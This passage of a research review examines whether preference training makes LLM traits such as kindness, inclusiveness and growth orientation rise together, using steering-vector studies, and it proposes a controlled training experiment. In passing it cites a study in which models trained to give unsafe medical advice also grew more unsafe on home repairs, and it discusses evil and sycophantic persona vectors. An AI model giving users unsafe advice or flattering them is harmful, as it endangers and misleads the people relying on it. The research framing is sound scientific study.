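Base and tuned versions of three models showed similar overlap, so preference training isn't necessary for it. Cho and colleagues suspect the overlap comes from web text, where people use "good" for kind acts, correct sentences and expensive objects. But the experiment tested how models judge sentences, not how they treat users. A model could give a cruel sentence a lower grammar score without becoming kinder when its own grammar improves. The finding is more directly relevant to the halo effect, since a model with this bias would be poor at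 judging qualities separately in morally charged answers.

### How far other traits move

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) measures how much steering a model towards one value changes its choices about another. It uses two dimensions from the World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and includes whether children should learn independence or obedience. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and includes trust in other people and acceptance of homosexuality, so it partly overlaps with inclusiveness.

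The researchers turned the survey's topics into practical choices, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones, and calculated how likely the model was to choose each option. They then steered three small tuned models along one dimension at a time and calculated an entanglement ratio:

$$E = \frac{|\Delta d_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta d_{\text{intended}}|}$$

A ratio of 0 means that steering changed only the intended dimension, and 1 means that it changed both equally. The ratio averaged 0.72 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.77 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.81 for Qwen3 4B, so the unintended dimension changed about three quarters as much as the intended one.

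Across countries, people's positions on the two dimensions correlate at 0.474. Dang and colleagues conclude that the models mirror a real connection between these values. That is plausible, but the correlation isn't directly comparable to the steering ratio. If both dimensions had the same spread across countries, we would expect a country one point higher on the first to be 0.474 points higher on the second. By that standard, steering links the dimensions more tightly than human culture does. The ratio also ignores the direction of the unintended change, and any side effect of adding a vector increases it. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the unintended change is specific to these values.

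The entanglement also varied with context. When the researchers combined steering with a detailed description of a person from a particular country, Llama's ratio fell to 0.53 overall and 0.36 for legal scenarios but was 0.83 for workplace ones. A fixed connection between two directions wouldn't explain such large differences unless later layers use the directions differently in different situations.

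Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, studied spillover among the Big Five personality traits. They made vectors from short statements about oneself, such as "I like to see the best in others", and gradually increased the steering strength in 13 tuned models. At each step, a classifier scored all five traits in the models' answers to everyday situations. For each steered trait i and other trait j, M_ij is the correlation between the two scores over these steps, averaged over steering towards i and away from it. If we number the traits from 1 to 5, the researchers' measure of spillover, λ, is the average size of these correlations, ignoring their signs, over all 20 pairings of a steered trait with another trait:

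$$\lambda = \frac{|M_{12}| + |M_{13}| + \dots + |M_{54}|}{20}$$

The result was 0.4 for Qwen3-8B, 0.6 for Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, and 0.7 for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-1.7B.

Blas and colleagues describe λ as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but λ is based on correlations, which don't measure how far a score moves. If steering steadily raises agreeableness from 2 to 5 and openness from 3.00 to 3.05, the two correlate at 1 even though openness has hardly changed.

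The choice of data also inflates λ. The researchers kept only scores that followed a roughly straight line as steering increased, with an R² of at least 0.75. Any two sets of scores that meet this requirement must correlate at 0.5 or more, positively or negatively. λ can fall below 0.5 mainly when the correlations for steering towards and away from a trait have opposite signs and cancel out. The share of scores that passed is more informative. It was 96% for steered traits and 56% for the others, so steering had a much less regular effect on the traits it didn't target.

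The signs of the correlations are relevant to a general factor. In one common theory of personality, agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism go together, and so do extraversion and openness. A general factor of desirable traits would predict the same signs. Blas and colleagues counted a match only if every available correlation for a pair had the expected sign, whichever trait they steered and in either direction:

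| Expected pattern | Models that showed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness rises with conscientiousness | 10 |
| Agreeableness rises as neuroticism falls | 9 |
| Openness rises with extraversion | 4 |
| Conscientiousness rises as neuroticism falls | 1 |

No model showed all four patterns. This is evidence against a strong general factor, although a single wrong sign was enough to rule out a match.

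### The Schwartz circle in activations

Unlike a general factor, Schwartz's theory predicts that some good values should point in roughly opposite directions. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested this with vectors for Schwartz's ten values. They had models answer 26,334 real user messages, once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers calculated a steering vector for each condition. They then found the direction that the two vectors for each value had most in common.

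In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first two principal components of these ten shared directions captured 72.5% of the variance, whereas ten unrelated directions would give about 22%. On a map of the two components, related values grouped much as they do on Schwartz's circle. After the researchers rotated and scaled the map to fit the circle, the R² for the circle's four broad regions was about 0.6 to 0.7.

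People generally approve of both benevolence and achievement, so if the network represented values only by how good they are, we wouldn't expect it to place the two in different regions. The circle separates them, which is evidence that the network doesn't represent values only this way. But, as with the two dimensions found in Olmo, the analysis can't rule out a general direction for "good" alongside the circle, because it normally removes whatever all ten directions share.

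The study also found that vectors can overlap because of the instructions used to produce them. For each value, Han and Lim's team subtracted the vector found without an instruction from the vector found with one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476. Steering the models along the average difference made them follow instructions more closely, even in tasks unrelated to values, such as translating with a specified gender.

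A shared component like this can make unrelated traits look similar. Suppose k, i and c are vectors of equal length for kindness, inclusiveness and following instructions, all at right angles to one another. If the prompts produce the vectors k + c and i + c, the cosine between them is 0.5, even though the cosine between k and i is 0. Researchers can reduce this effect by giving an instruction for both sets of answers, such as to be kind for one and unkind for the other, so that much of c cancels out.

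### Does an assistant character link the traits?

Under the persona explanation, traits move together because they belong to the same character. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to study such traits. They prompted a model to show a trait and then its opposite, kept the answers that did so, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. Most persona vectors represent a single trait, so they don't show on their own whether a character ties several traits together.

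In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction representing the assistant's character as a whole. They prompted three open models to play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The first principal component of these averages ran from theatrical and fantastical roles, such as ghosts and pirates, to roles like reviewer and consultant, and the models' default assistant was close to one end. The correlation between any two models' versions of this component was above 0.92. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average across all roles. Steering towards the assistant's end made models more helpful and harmless, while steering away from it made them more likely to take on other characters.

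The researchers also made vectors for 240 traits. The five closest to each default assistant were:

| Model | Closest traits |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious |
| Qwen 3 32B | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous |
| Llama 3.3 70B | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive |

Llama's assistant character is close to kindness. Qwen's combines generosity with being educational, which is close to growth orientation. Gemma's is mainly calm and orderly. An assistant character may therefore link kindness to other traits in some models but not all.

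Two trait directions can both be close to the Assistant Axis without being close to each other. If kindness and growth orientation each have a cosine of 0.5 with the axis, the cosine between them can be anything from −0.5 to 1. Steering along the axis would probably increase both traits, but steering towards kindness might reduce growth orientation.

Some variation in kindness also seems to be separate from the assistant character. In Qwen, the third component, at right angles to the first, ran from caregivers and counsellors to hackers and spies. Lu and colleagues tentatively describe it as a range from empathetic to blunt. The default assistant was near an extreme only on the first component, so Qwen could presumably become warmer or blunter while still acting as an assistant.

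High default scores make these traits hard to study. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) made vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 for it without steering and gained no more than 10 points from steering. Empathy, patience and gentleness met this definition in both models, as did curiosity in agentic tasks. Steering, like training, can't do much to raise a score that is already near its ceiling, so if adding a kindness vector leaves inclusiveness unchanged, that tells us little about whether the two are linked. Subtracting the vector would be a better test.

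### Steering several traits at once

If two traits depend on the same direction, it should be difficult to increase one while reducing the other. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, which included sarcasm, optimism and the Big Five. They compared each trait's score with the highest score it reached when steered alone:

| Type of pair | Both traits stayed strong | One trait dominated | Both fell sharply |
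|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural trait and one steerable trait | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

The two vectors often interfered with each other, but that isn't evidence that they share a direction. The researchers applied both vectors at maximum strength, and two large changes to the activations could disrupt the model's writing whatever the vectors represent. They didn't compare the results with those from random vectors to rule this out.

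Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, tried to prevent interference among the Big Five personality traits. They trained classifiers to tell high from low levels of a trait and used each classifier's weights as a steering vector, instead of subtracting averages. When they trained the classifiers separately, some of the vectors overlapped, including those for extraversion and openness. They then trained the classifiers one after another, on activations already steered by varying amounts with the earlier vectors. Each new classifier had to recognise its trait despite those changes, which greatly reduced the overlap.

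To test the method, they tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted and neurotic but less agreeable. They scored its answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5:

| Method | Extraversion (aim: higher) | Neuroticism (aim: higher) | Agreeableness (aim: lower) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Separately trained vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
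| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

A single dimension of goodness would not allow this shift, because extraversion is desirable while neuroticism and low agreeableness are not. The result covers only one combination of traits, measured in answers of at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), but it suggests that overlap between vectors can depend on how researchers find them and needn't be a fixed limit of the network.

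But traits that researchers can separate may still move together in training. Hoppe and colleagues looked for directions that weren't affected by the other traits. Ordinary preference training doesn't separate traits this way, so it may change the model along whatever mixture of traits distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones.

### Before and after preference training

Most of these experiments studied only tuned models, so they can't show whether preference training created the overlap. Apart from the comparison of base and tuned models' judgements of morality, grammar and price, there is some evidence from role-playing. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on answers written by the tuned version and found almost the same principal components as in the tuned version. This suggests the base model already distinguished these roles in similar ways. But because the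 tuned model wrote the answers, the result doesn't show that the base model would combine the same traits in its own writing.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B, through pre-training and tuning. They made vectors for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, although humour developed much later than evil. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, but could still steer the finished chat model.

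Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added vectors from the base model to its versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. SFT weakened only the impolite vector's effect. The evil and sycophantic vectors lost much of their effect after DPO, and reinforcement learning changed little. They conclude that pre-training creates these directions and later training mostly adjusts how strongly the model expresses them.

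This is close to the comparison we need because it uses the same vectors before and after preference training. But the results cover only each vector's effect on its own trait. To learn whether DPO makes traits move together, we would need to know whether the kindness vector changes inclusiveness and growth orientation more after DPO than before, and whether the angles between the three vectors have narrowed.

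Even if the angles and effects stayed the same, training could still cause a correlation between models, because developers may push their models by different amounts along a direction that already existed after pre-training. So researchers would also have to measure how far DPO moves the model's ordinary answers along each vector.

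## What experiments would separate training effects from other causes?

No published experiment appears to have rewarded kindness while keeping inclusiveness and growth orientation balanced in the training data, then measured all three. Such an experiment would help because the rival explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
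| Web text | Rewarding kindness also raises the traits that go with kindness in the starting model's answers, in proportion to how closely they go with it | The other traits change by amounts unrelated to that pattern, or changing the pattern in the text makes no difference |
| Preference data | All three traits rise when the preferred answers combine them, and much less when the data are balanced | Balanced and combined data have the same effect |
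| Persona | Other traits also change on topics outside the training data, and they are the ones that kind characters usually have | The changes stay within the trained topics |
| Deliberate design | Each company's models have the combination of traits that the company asked for, even if it is unusual | Models show the usual combination when their developers asked for a different one |
| Measurement | The traits rise together when one judge or questionnaire scores them all, but not when separate raters do | The joint rise appears with separate raters and unrelated methods |
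| Any further training | The traits also rise after training on an irrelevant preference or on random choices | Models trained in these ways don't change |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, so experiments should estimate how much each contributes. A laboratory experiment also can't rule out deliberate design, because companies might have asked for all three traits even if training one raises the others.

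### Eight answers to each request

The researchers would collect about 4,000 requests for advice, like the choir organiser's, and have a language model write eight answers to each, one for every combination of high and low kindness, inclusiveness and growth orientation. An answer that is kind and growth-oriented but not inclusive might thank the organiser, suggest that the newcomer leave, and propose a harder piece for the remaining singers to learn. One that is only inclusive might say curtly that an amateur choir should take anyone and that nobody needs to read music. Growth-oriented answers should focus on helping people learn and not mention outdoing others, so that growth orientation doesn't overlap with achievement.

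The eight answers should have the same length and quality. Raters should judge quality by whether the advice is accurate and usable, and ignore tone. If they count coldness as a defect, the unkind answers will need better advice to get the same quality score, and training will then reward worse advice along with kindness.

Different people should rate the answers for kindness, inclusiveness, growth orientation and quality without knowing which combination the writer intended. If the kind answers get higher inclusiveness ratings than the unkind ones, the writer should revise the answers. If no revision removes the difference, readers may regard kindness as part of inclusiveness, in which case the experiment couldn't treat them as separate traits.

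These checks matter because labels can be badly wrong, as many of the empathy labels in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* were. But readers can recognise the combinations that a text was written to show. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a model write options that each combined a value with a surface feature, such as a formal style. People correctly identified which option represented which combination in 98% of 210 trials.

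### Six training sets

The researchers would build six sets of 4,000 comparisons from these answers, with one pair per request. Making the sets equal in size avoids comparing a value trained on 30,000 pairs with one trained on 600.

In the kindness set, the kinder answer always wins. Each request offers 16 possible pairs of a kind and an unkind answer. The kind answer is more inclusive in four of these pairs, less inclusive in four and equally inclusive in eight, and the same split holds for growth orientation. The researchers would draw evenly from all 16 pairs to create deconfounded preference data, in which inclusiveness and growth orientation don't help to predict the winner. Using only the four pairs that differ in kindness alone would give a model no evidence about whether inclusiveness matters, and the model might still behave as if it does.

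The inclusiveness and growth sets would follow the same rule. In the bundled set, an answer with all three traits always beats an answer with none. In the format set, both answers have the same traits, and the one laid out as a list beats the one in paragraphs. The sixth set uses the same pairs as the three value sets, but with the winners chosen at random.

The format and random sets are controls. If inclusiveness rises after training on the random set, where winners are chosen at random, the cause must be something other than the preference, such as exposure to carefully written advice. If it rises after training on the format set but not the random set, learning any consistent preference may be enough to raise it.

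Choosing a starting model is also difficult, because a base model doesn't reliably answer requests and a developer's SFT may already have changed the model's values. To address this, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* sampled about 50,000 examples from a public SFT dataset and used another model to remove every example relevant to any of the 66 values it studied. It then trained each base model on 19,748 of the remaining examples, so that the model could follow instructions before value training began.

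### Tying traits together and pulling them apart

In the bundled set, the preferred answers are kind, inclusive and growth-oriented all at once, so the training data don't show which trait made them preferred. To find out which trait the model learned to prefer, researchers would compare the probabilities it assigns to two answers to new requests, one that is kind but neither inclusive nor growth-oriented, and one that is inclusive and growth-oriented but unkind. They should measure how much each probability changed from before training to after, because one answer may have been more likely from the start.

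Ashkinaze and colleagues set a precedent by tying values to style in a prompt and then separating them. Models followed the value only 30% of the time. The experiment combined 11 values with 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal forms of address.

Every model followed the value less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Forty examples worked no better than five. Telling the models to focus on the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning. The rate was 42% for universalism, the value closest to inclusiveness, and among the lowest for self-improvement.

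The surface feature and the value both fitted every example, so a model that follows the feature isn't necessarily making a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe this perfect match as a worst case, and real preference data would usually contain some examples that separate the two. Their result is still a good reason to vary style in the eight-answer experiment, because if every kind answer used exclamation marks, a model could learn to prefer exclamation marks and still score as kinder.

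### The transfer matrix

The main result would be a table showing how much each value changes when training raises another. Write ȳ_j^(i) for the average score on value j among models trained for value i, and ȳ_j^(0) for the average among models trained on random winners. The transfer from i to j is

$$T(i,j) = \frac{\bar{y}_j^{(i)} - \bar{y}_j^{(0)}}{\bar{y}_i^{(i)} - \bar{y}_i^{(0)}}$$

If rewarding kindness raises kindness by 10 points and inclusiveness by 4, the transfer is 0.4. This ratio is unreliable unless training changes kindness substantially, because dividing by a number close to zero can give extreme results. The starting model should therefore score well below the maximum on kindness, so that training has room to raise it.

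The earlier formula for how rewarding one trait moves another predicts this number in advance. With S again as the covariance matrix of the traits among the starting model's answers to a single request, rewarding only value i moves each value j in proportion to S(i,j), so

$$T(i,j) = \frac{S(i,j)}{S(i,i)}$$

This is the slope of the line that best predicts value j from value i, and it doesn't depend on how strongly the developer trains the model. Balanced data can't prevent all transfer because it doesn't change how the traits vary together in the model's own answers.

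To estimate S, the researchers would have the starting model answer each request many times and use separate judges to score each trait. They would calculate the covariances between trait scores within each request, then average them across requests. Pooling all the answers would distort the estimate, because condolence letters call for more kindness and less talk of learning than study plans do, regardless of the model's habits.

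Errors in the kindness scores inflate S(i,i) and make the predicted transfer too small. If a quarter of the variance in the scores is error, the prediction will be a quarter too low. With two independent judges for kindness, the researchers could replace the variance with the covariance between the two judges' scores, which independent errors don't inflate.

Here is an example with invented numbers on a 100-point scale, in which the researchers reward only kindness:

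| | Kindness | Inclusiveness | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance with kindness before training | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Predicted transfer from kindness | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Change after training, compared with random winners | +8.0 | +3.2 | +4.0 |
| Observed transfer from kindness | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The observed transfer for inclusiveness matches the prediction, so we wouldn't need a persona or a flaw in the preference data to explain it. The match doesn't show where the starting model learned the pattern, although web text is the obvious candidate if SFT was neutral.

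Growth should have risen by only 0.8 points but rose by 4, so something else must have contributed. The kind answers in the training set may have been slightly more encouraging than the unkind ones, which would show up in the raters' scores. Judges may also have mistaken a gentle tone for support for learning. If so, the extra rise should shrink with different judges or blunter answers. Or the model may have become more like a supportive teacher in general.

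The researchers could also use the persona explanation to make a prediction before training. They could have the starting model play a few hundred characters and calculate each character's average kindness and growth orientation over many requests. If characters who are one point kinder are on average half a point more growth-oriented, a shift in character should produce a transfer of about 0.5. A similar excess on topics outside the training set would further support the explanation.

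Transfer could also fall below the prediction, for either of two reasons. Inclusiveness varies independently of the winner in the kindness set, so the model might learn to ignore it and become kinder in ways that don't make its answers more inclusive. Or DPO might fall short of the formula's optimum because it doesn't train on the model's own answers. Repeating the kindness experiment with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on the same pairs, would help separate these explanations.

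Transfer measured in points can look one-sided even when the formula holds. If the variance of growth in this example is 25, rewarding growth should raise kindness by 0.4 points for each point of growth, while rewarding kindness should raise growth by 0.1 points for each point of kindness. Both figures correspond to a correlation of 0.2. The researchers should therefore convert scores to standard deviations before they compare directions.

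### An existing transfer table

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* comes closest to this design. It reports training two Olmo and two Qwen base models for 49 values, one value at a time, and testing every resulting model on 66 values drawn from Claude's constitution. Kindness, inclusiveness and growth orientation aren't among the 66 by name, but some of the 66 are close to them, such as consideration for third parties and helping users develop their own judgement.

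The tests put the model in situations where two values recommend different actions. If a is the starting model's average score on a value, from 0 to 1, and a′ is its score after training, the effect is

$$G = \begin{cases} (a'-a)/(1-a) & \text{if the score rises} \\ (a'-a)/a & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as an effect of 0.5, because it closes half the gap to a perfect score. Training the smaller Qwen model with DPO had an average effect of 0.33 on the target value. The average for other values, ignoring whether they rose or fell, was 0.18, so there was a lot of transfer.

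But the study compares each model with its starting point, not with a copy trained on pairs whose winners were chosen at random, so some of the 0.18 could be a side effect of any DPO training. The researchers also took their pairs from existing preference datasets and assigned each pair to a single value. An answer that is better on that value may also be better on others, and they didn't balance the others.

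The study also lets us check whether transfer is symmetrical, as the formula predicts for standardised scores. The researchers averaged the effects in both directions for each pair of values, then correlated these averages with the original effects and got 0.89. But each average contains the original effect, so the correlation would be about 0.71 even if the effects in the two directions were unrelated. A correlation of 0.89 implies that the effects in the two directions correlate at only about 0.6. Noise probably explains part of the difference between directions, and the measure G could also make symmetrical transfer look uneven.

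The researchers tried to predict transfer between values before training. Similarity between two values' written definitions had a correlation of only 0.05 with transfer, compared with 0.45 for similarity between their persona vectors. When the researchers used persona vectors to sort a longer list of values into four groups, one group included healthy relationships and users' emotional growth, while another covered the welfare of society and third parties. This suggests that kindness might transfer more to growth than to inclusiveness, although the groups are broad.

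Sun and colleagues instead used the preference data to predict the changes during Olmo's DPO stage, and their predictions correlated at 0.741 with the actual changes. The eight-answer experiment could compare predictions from the data with predictions from the starting model's covariances. With balanced data, the two sets of predictions should differ most for the values that the researchers didn't reward.

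### Separating the base model from the data

To learn whether the results depend on the base model, the researchers would train several base models on each of the six sets and repeat every combination with different random seeds. A seed determines chance events in training, such as the order of the examples. We can write the final score for base b, dataset d and seed s as

$$y_{bds} = \mu + B_b + D_d + (BD)_{bd} + \varepsilon_{bds}$$

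where μ is the overall average, B is the effect of the base model, D is the effect of the data, BD is their interaction and ε is the variation between seeds. An interaction means that the same data have different effects on different bases.

Here are invented average scores for two bases and two datasets:

| | Kindness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Base A, random winners | 60 | 50 |
| Base A, kindness rewarded | 70 | 54 |
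| Base B, random winners | 58 | 60 |
| Base B, kindness rewarded | 68 | 72 |

The variance of inclusiveness is 69. The two bases average 52 and 66, each 7 points from the overall average of 59, so the base accounts for 7², or 49. The two datasets average 55 and 63, each 4 points from the overall average, so the data accounts for 4², or 16. The remaining 4 comes from the interaction, because rewarding kindness raised inclusiveness more in base B (12 points) than in base A (4 points). The base accounts for 71% of the variance, the data for 23% and the interaction for 6%.

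To explain why kindness and inclusiveness *correlate*, we also need to divide their covariance in the same way. In this example, the covariance is 13. The data contribute +20, and the bases contribute −7 because base A is slightly kinder but much less inclusive than the other base. The correlation across the four averages is only 0.31, even though rewarding kindness raised inclusiveness in both bases. A researcher with only the finished models would probably underestimate the effect of training.

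All these shares depend on which bases and datasets the researchers chose. More varied bases would increase the share due to the base, so the 71% figure doesn't necessarily apply to language models in general.

Some results suggest that the effects of training may depend only modestly on the base model. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, the transfer tables for any two base models correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 after DPO and at 0.87 to 0.94 after SFT. The correlations between DPO and SFT tables were only 0.58 to 0.69. The training method may therefore matter more than the base model, but the two methods also used different data. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found similar consistency in transfer between topics. As models learned to give unsafe medical advice, their unsafe advice on home repairs increased along roughly the same line in different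 model families and sizes.

But high correlations show only that the pattern of effects is similar. If every effect were twice as large in one base model as in another, the two tables would still correlate perfectly. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO worked better when the SFT model already leaned towards the preferred opinion, which is a reason to expect the size of the effects to differ between base models.

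### How many training runs?

A single run can be misleading because the seed affects the result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models five times with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Side effects can vary even more relative to their size. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training a model's response style increased stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 or 0.66 percentage points, depending on the random seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also found moderate variation between seeds in models' cognitive biases, but averaging over three seeds gave a pattern close to that of the original tuned model.

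The training run should be the unit of analysis. If a researcher trains one model for kindness and another on preference pairs with randomly chosen winners, then asks each 10,000 questions, the sample size is still one model per group. Asking more questions measures those two models more precisely but can't show whether training with another seed would give the same result. Suppose runs differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a test of 1,000 answers adds a standard error of 0.63 points. The combined standard deviation is 2.10 points, and collecting 100 times as many answers reduces it only to 2.00.

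Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, gives a simple rule for the number of runs. If s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference we want to detect between two groups, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{16s^2}{d^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For s = 2 and d = 3, n is 64/9, or 7.1, so each group needs about eight runs. The rule slightly underestimates n for small samples, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends an exact calculation for groups of fewer than about 30. Here, the exact calculation gives roughly a 73% chance of detection with seven runs per group and 80% with eight.

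With s = 2 and eight runs in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 2.1 points. In the kindness example, the 3.2-point rise in inclusiveness could therefore be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.3 points. If we ignore the uncertainty in kindness, the transfer lies between 0.13 and 0.67, so the match with the predicted 0.40 is only rough. Growth more clearly exceeds its predicted change of 0.8 points, because the interval for its measured change runs from 1.9 to 6.1.

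Some questions may need more than eight runs. The matrix has six transfers between different traits, so a stricter significance level makes sense. At 1%, the constant in Lehr's formula rises from 16 to 23.5, which gives 11 runs. Detecting a 3-point difference between the effects in two base models takes about 15 runs for each combination of base model and dataset, because the comparison involves four averages instead of two.

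The seed deviation is hard to estimate. If the results are normally distributed, then with three runs the true value could be from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. With eight runs, the range narrows to between two-thirds of the estimate and twice the estimate. Researchers should therefore begin with a pilot study and be ready to add runs.

Six training sets, three base models and eight seeds would require 144 runs. That is a lot, but the study of the 66 values trained 460 single-value models, some with about 30 billion parameters.

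### Changing how traits occur together in pretraining

The experiment so far takes the starting model as given. It could show that kindness transfers to inclusiveness as the model's own answers predict, but not that web text put the pattern there. For that, researchers would have to change how often the two traits occur together in the pretraining text but not how common each one is, as in these invented mixtures:

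| Documents | Traits unrelated | Traits tied together |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and inclusive | 4% | 16% |
| Kind only | 16% | 4% |
| Inclusive only | 16% | 4% |
| Neither | 64% | 76% |

In both mixtures, 20% of documents are kind and 20% are inclusive, but the correlation between the traits is 0 in the first and 0.75 in the second. Growth orientation should be equally common in documents with both traits, only kindness, only inclusiveness, or neither. The researchers would then give every model the same neutral SFT and balanced preference data.

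If web text is the cause, kindness and inclusiveness should be more closely related in the answers of models trained on the second mixture, and rewarding kindness should raise these models' inclusiveness more. If the relation between the traits changes but the effect of rewarding kindness on inclusiveness doesn't, the formula is missing something important. If neither changes, the association may depend on something other than whole documents, such as how people describe kind characters.

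Choosing documents by their traits also changes their topics. If kind and inclusive documents come mainly from support forums, for example, the second mixture would contain more forum posts. Researchers could avoid this by having a model rewrite documents on the same topics, but that model might pass on its own associations. Liu and colleagues found that models picked up a partisan model's political leanings from its answers to mathematics questions, so checking the rewritten text for obvious values may not be enough.

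Pretraining runs are also the unit of analysis here. Pretraining one model on each mixture and fine-tuning both eight times gives eight estimates of the effect of fine-tuning, but only one comparison between the mixtures. If researchers pretrained several models on each mixture, they could probably train only small ones, which may write too poorly to show subtle differences in kindness.

Researchers could instead continue pretraining an existing base model on one mixture or the other, which would take less compute. There are signs that this can work. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* describes how teams led by Desiree Cho and Chloe Li have trained models on documents about desired principles or behaviour to improve how later alignment training generalises.

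If continued pretraining changed the transfer between kindness and inclusiveness, it would show that patterns in text can affect what preference training does, but not that the original web text created the model's existing association. A negative result would be harder to interpret because the added text would be tiny compared with the original corpus. Only pretraining a model from scratch can test whether the association forms without the pattern in the text.

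### Remaining confounds

Even with these controls, the writer of the eight answers, the raters and the model judges may share assumptions about what kindness looks like. If the kind answers contain encouragement that nobody notices, growth will rise for a reason the checks can't detect. Using several writers, and judges from different developers, would reduce this problem, but they may all have learned from similar text.

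Web text can now pass on the effects of earlier preference training, because people publish a lot of text written by chat assistants and recent base models have probably learned from some of it. A new base model could associate kindness with inclusiveness and growth because earlier assistants did, even if most human writers don't. Researchers could test this by comparing the covariances in models trained on text from before and after the release of ChatGPT, but newer models also differ in many other ways.

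The most serious limitation is that companies don't disclose most of the data they use to train their leading models. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that retraining models on such large datasets is difficult and sometimes impossible for outsiders. Even if the eight-answer experiment showed that balanced data prevent most of the joint rise in open models, Claude or ChatGPT might still have their combination of traits because their developers trained them on thousands of examples chosen to reward it. To find out, a company would have to retrain one of its models with those examples removed or balanced, or release enough of its data for others to do so.
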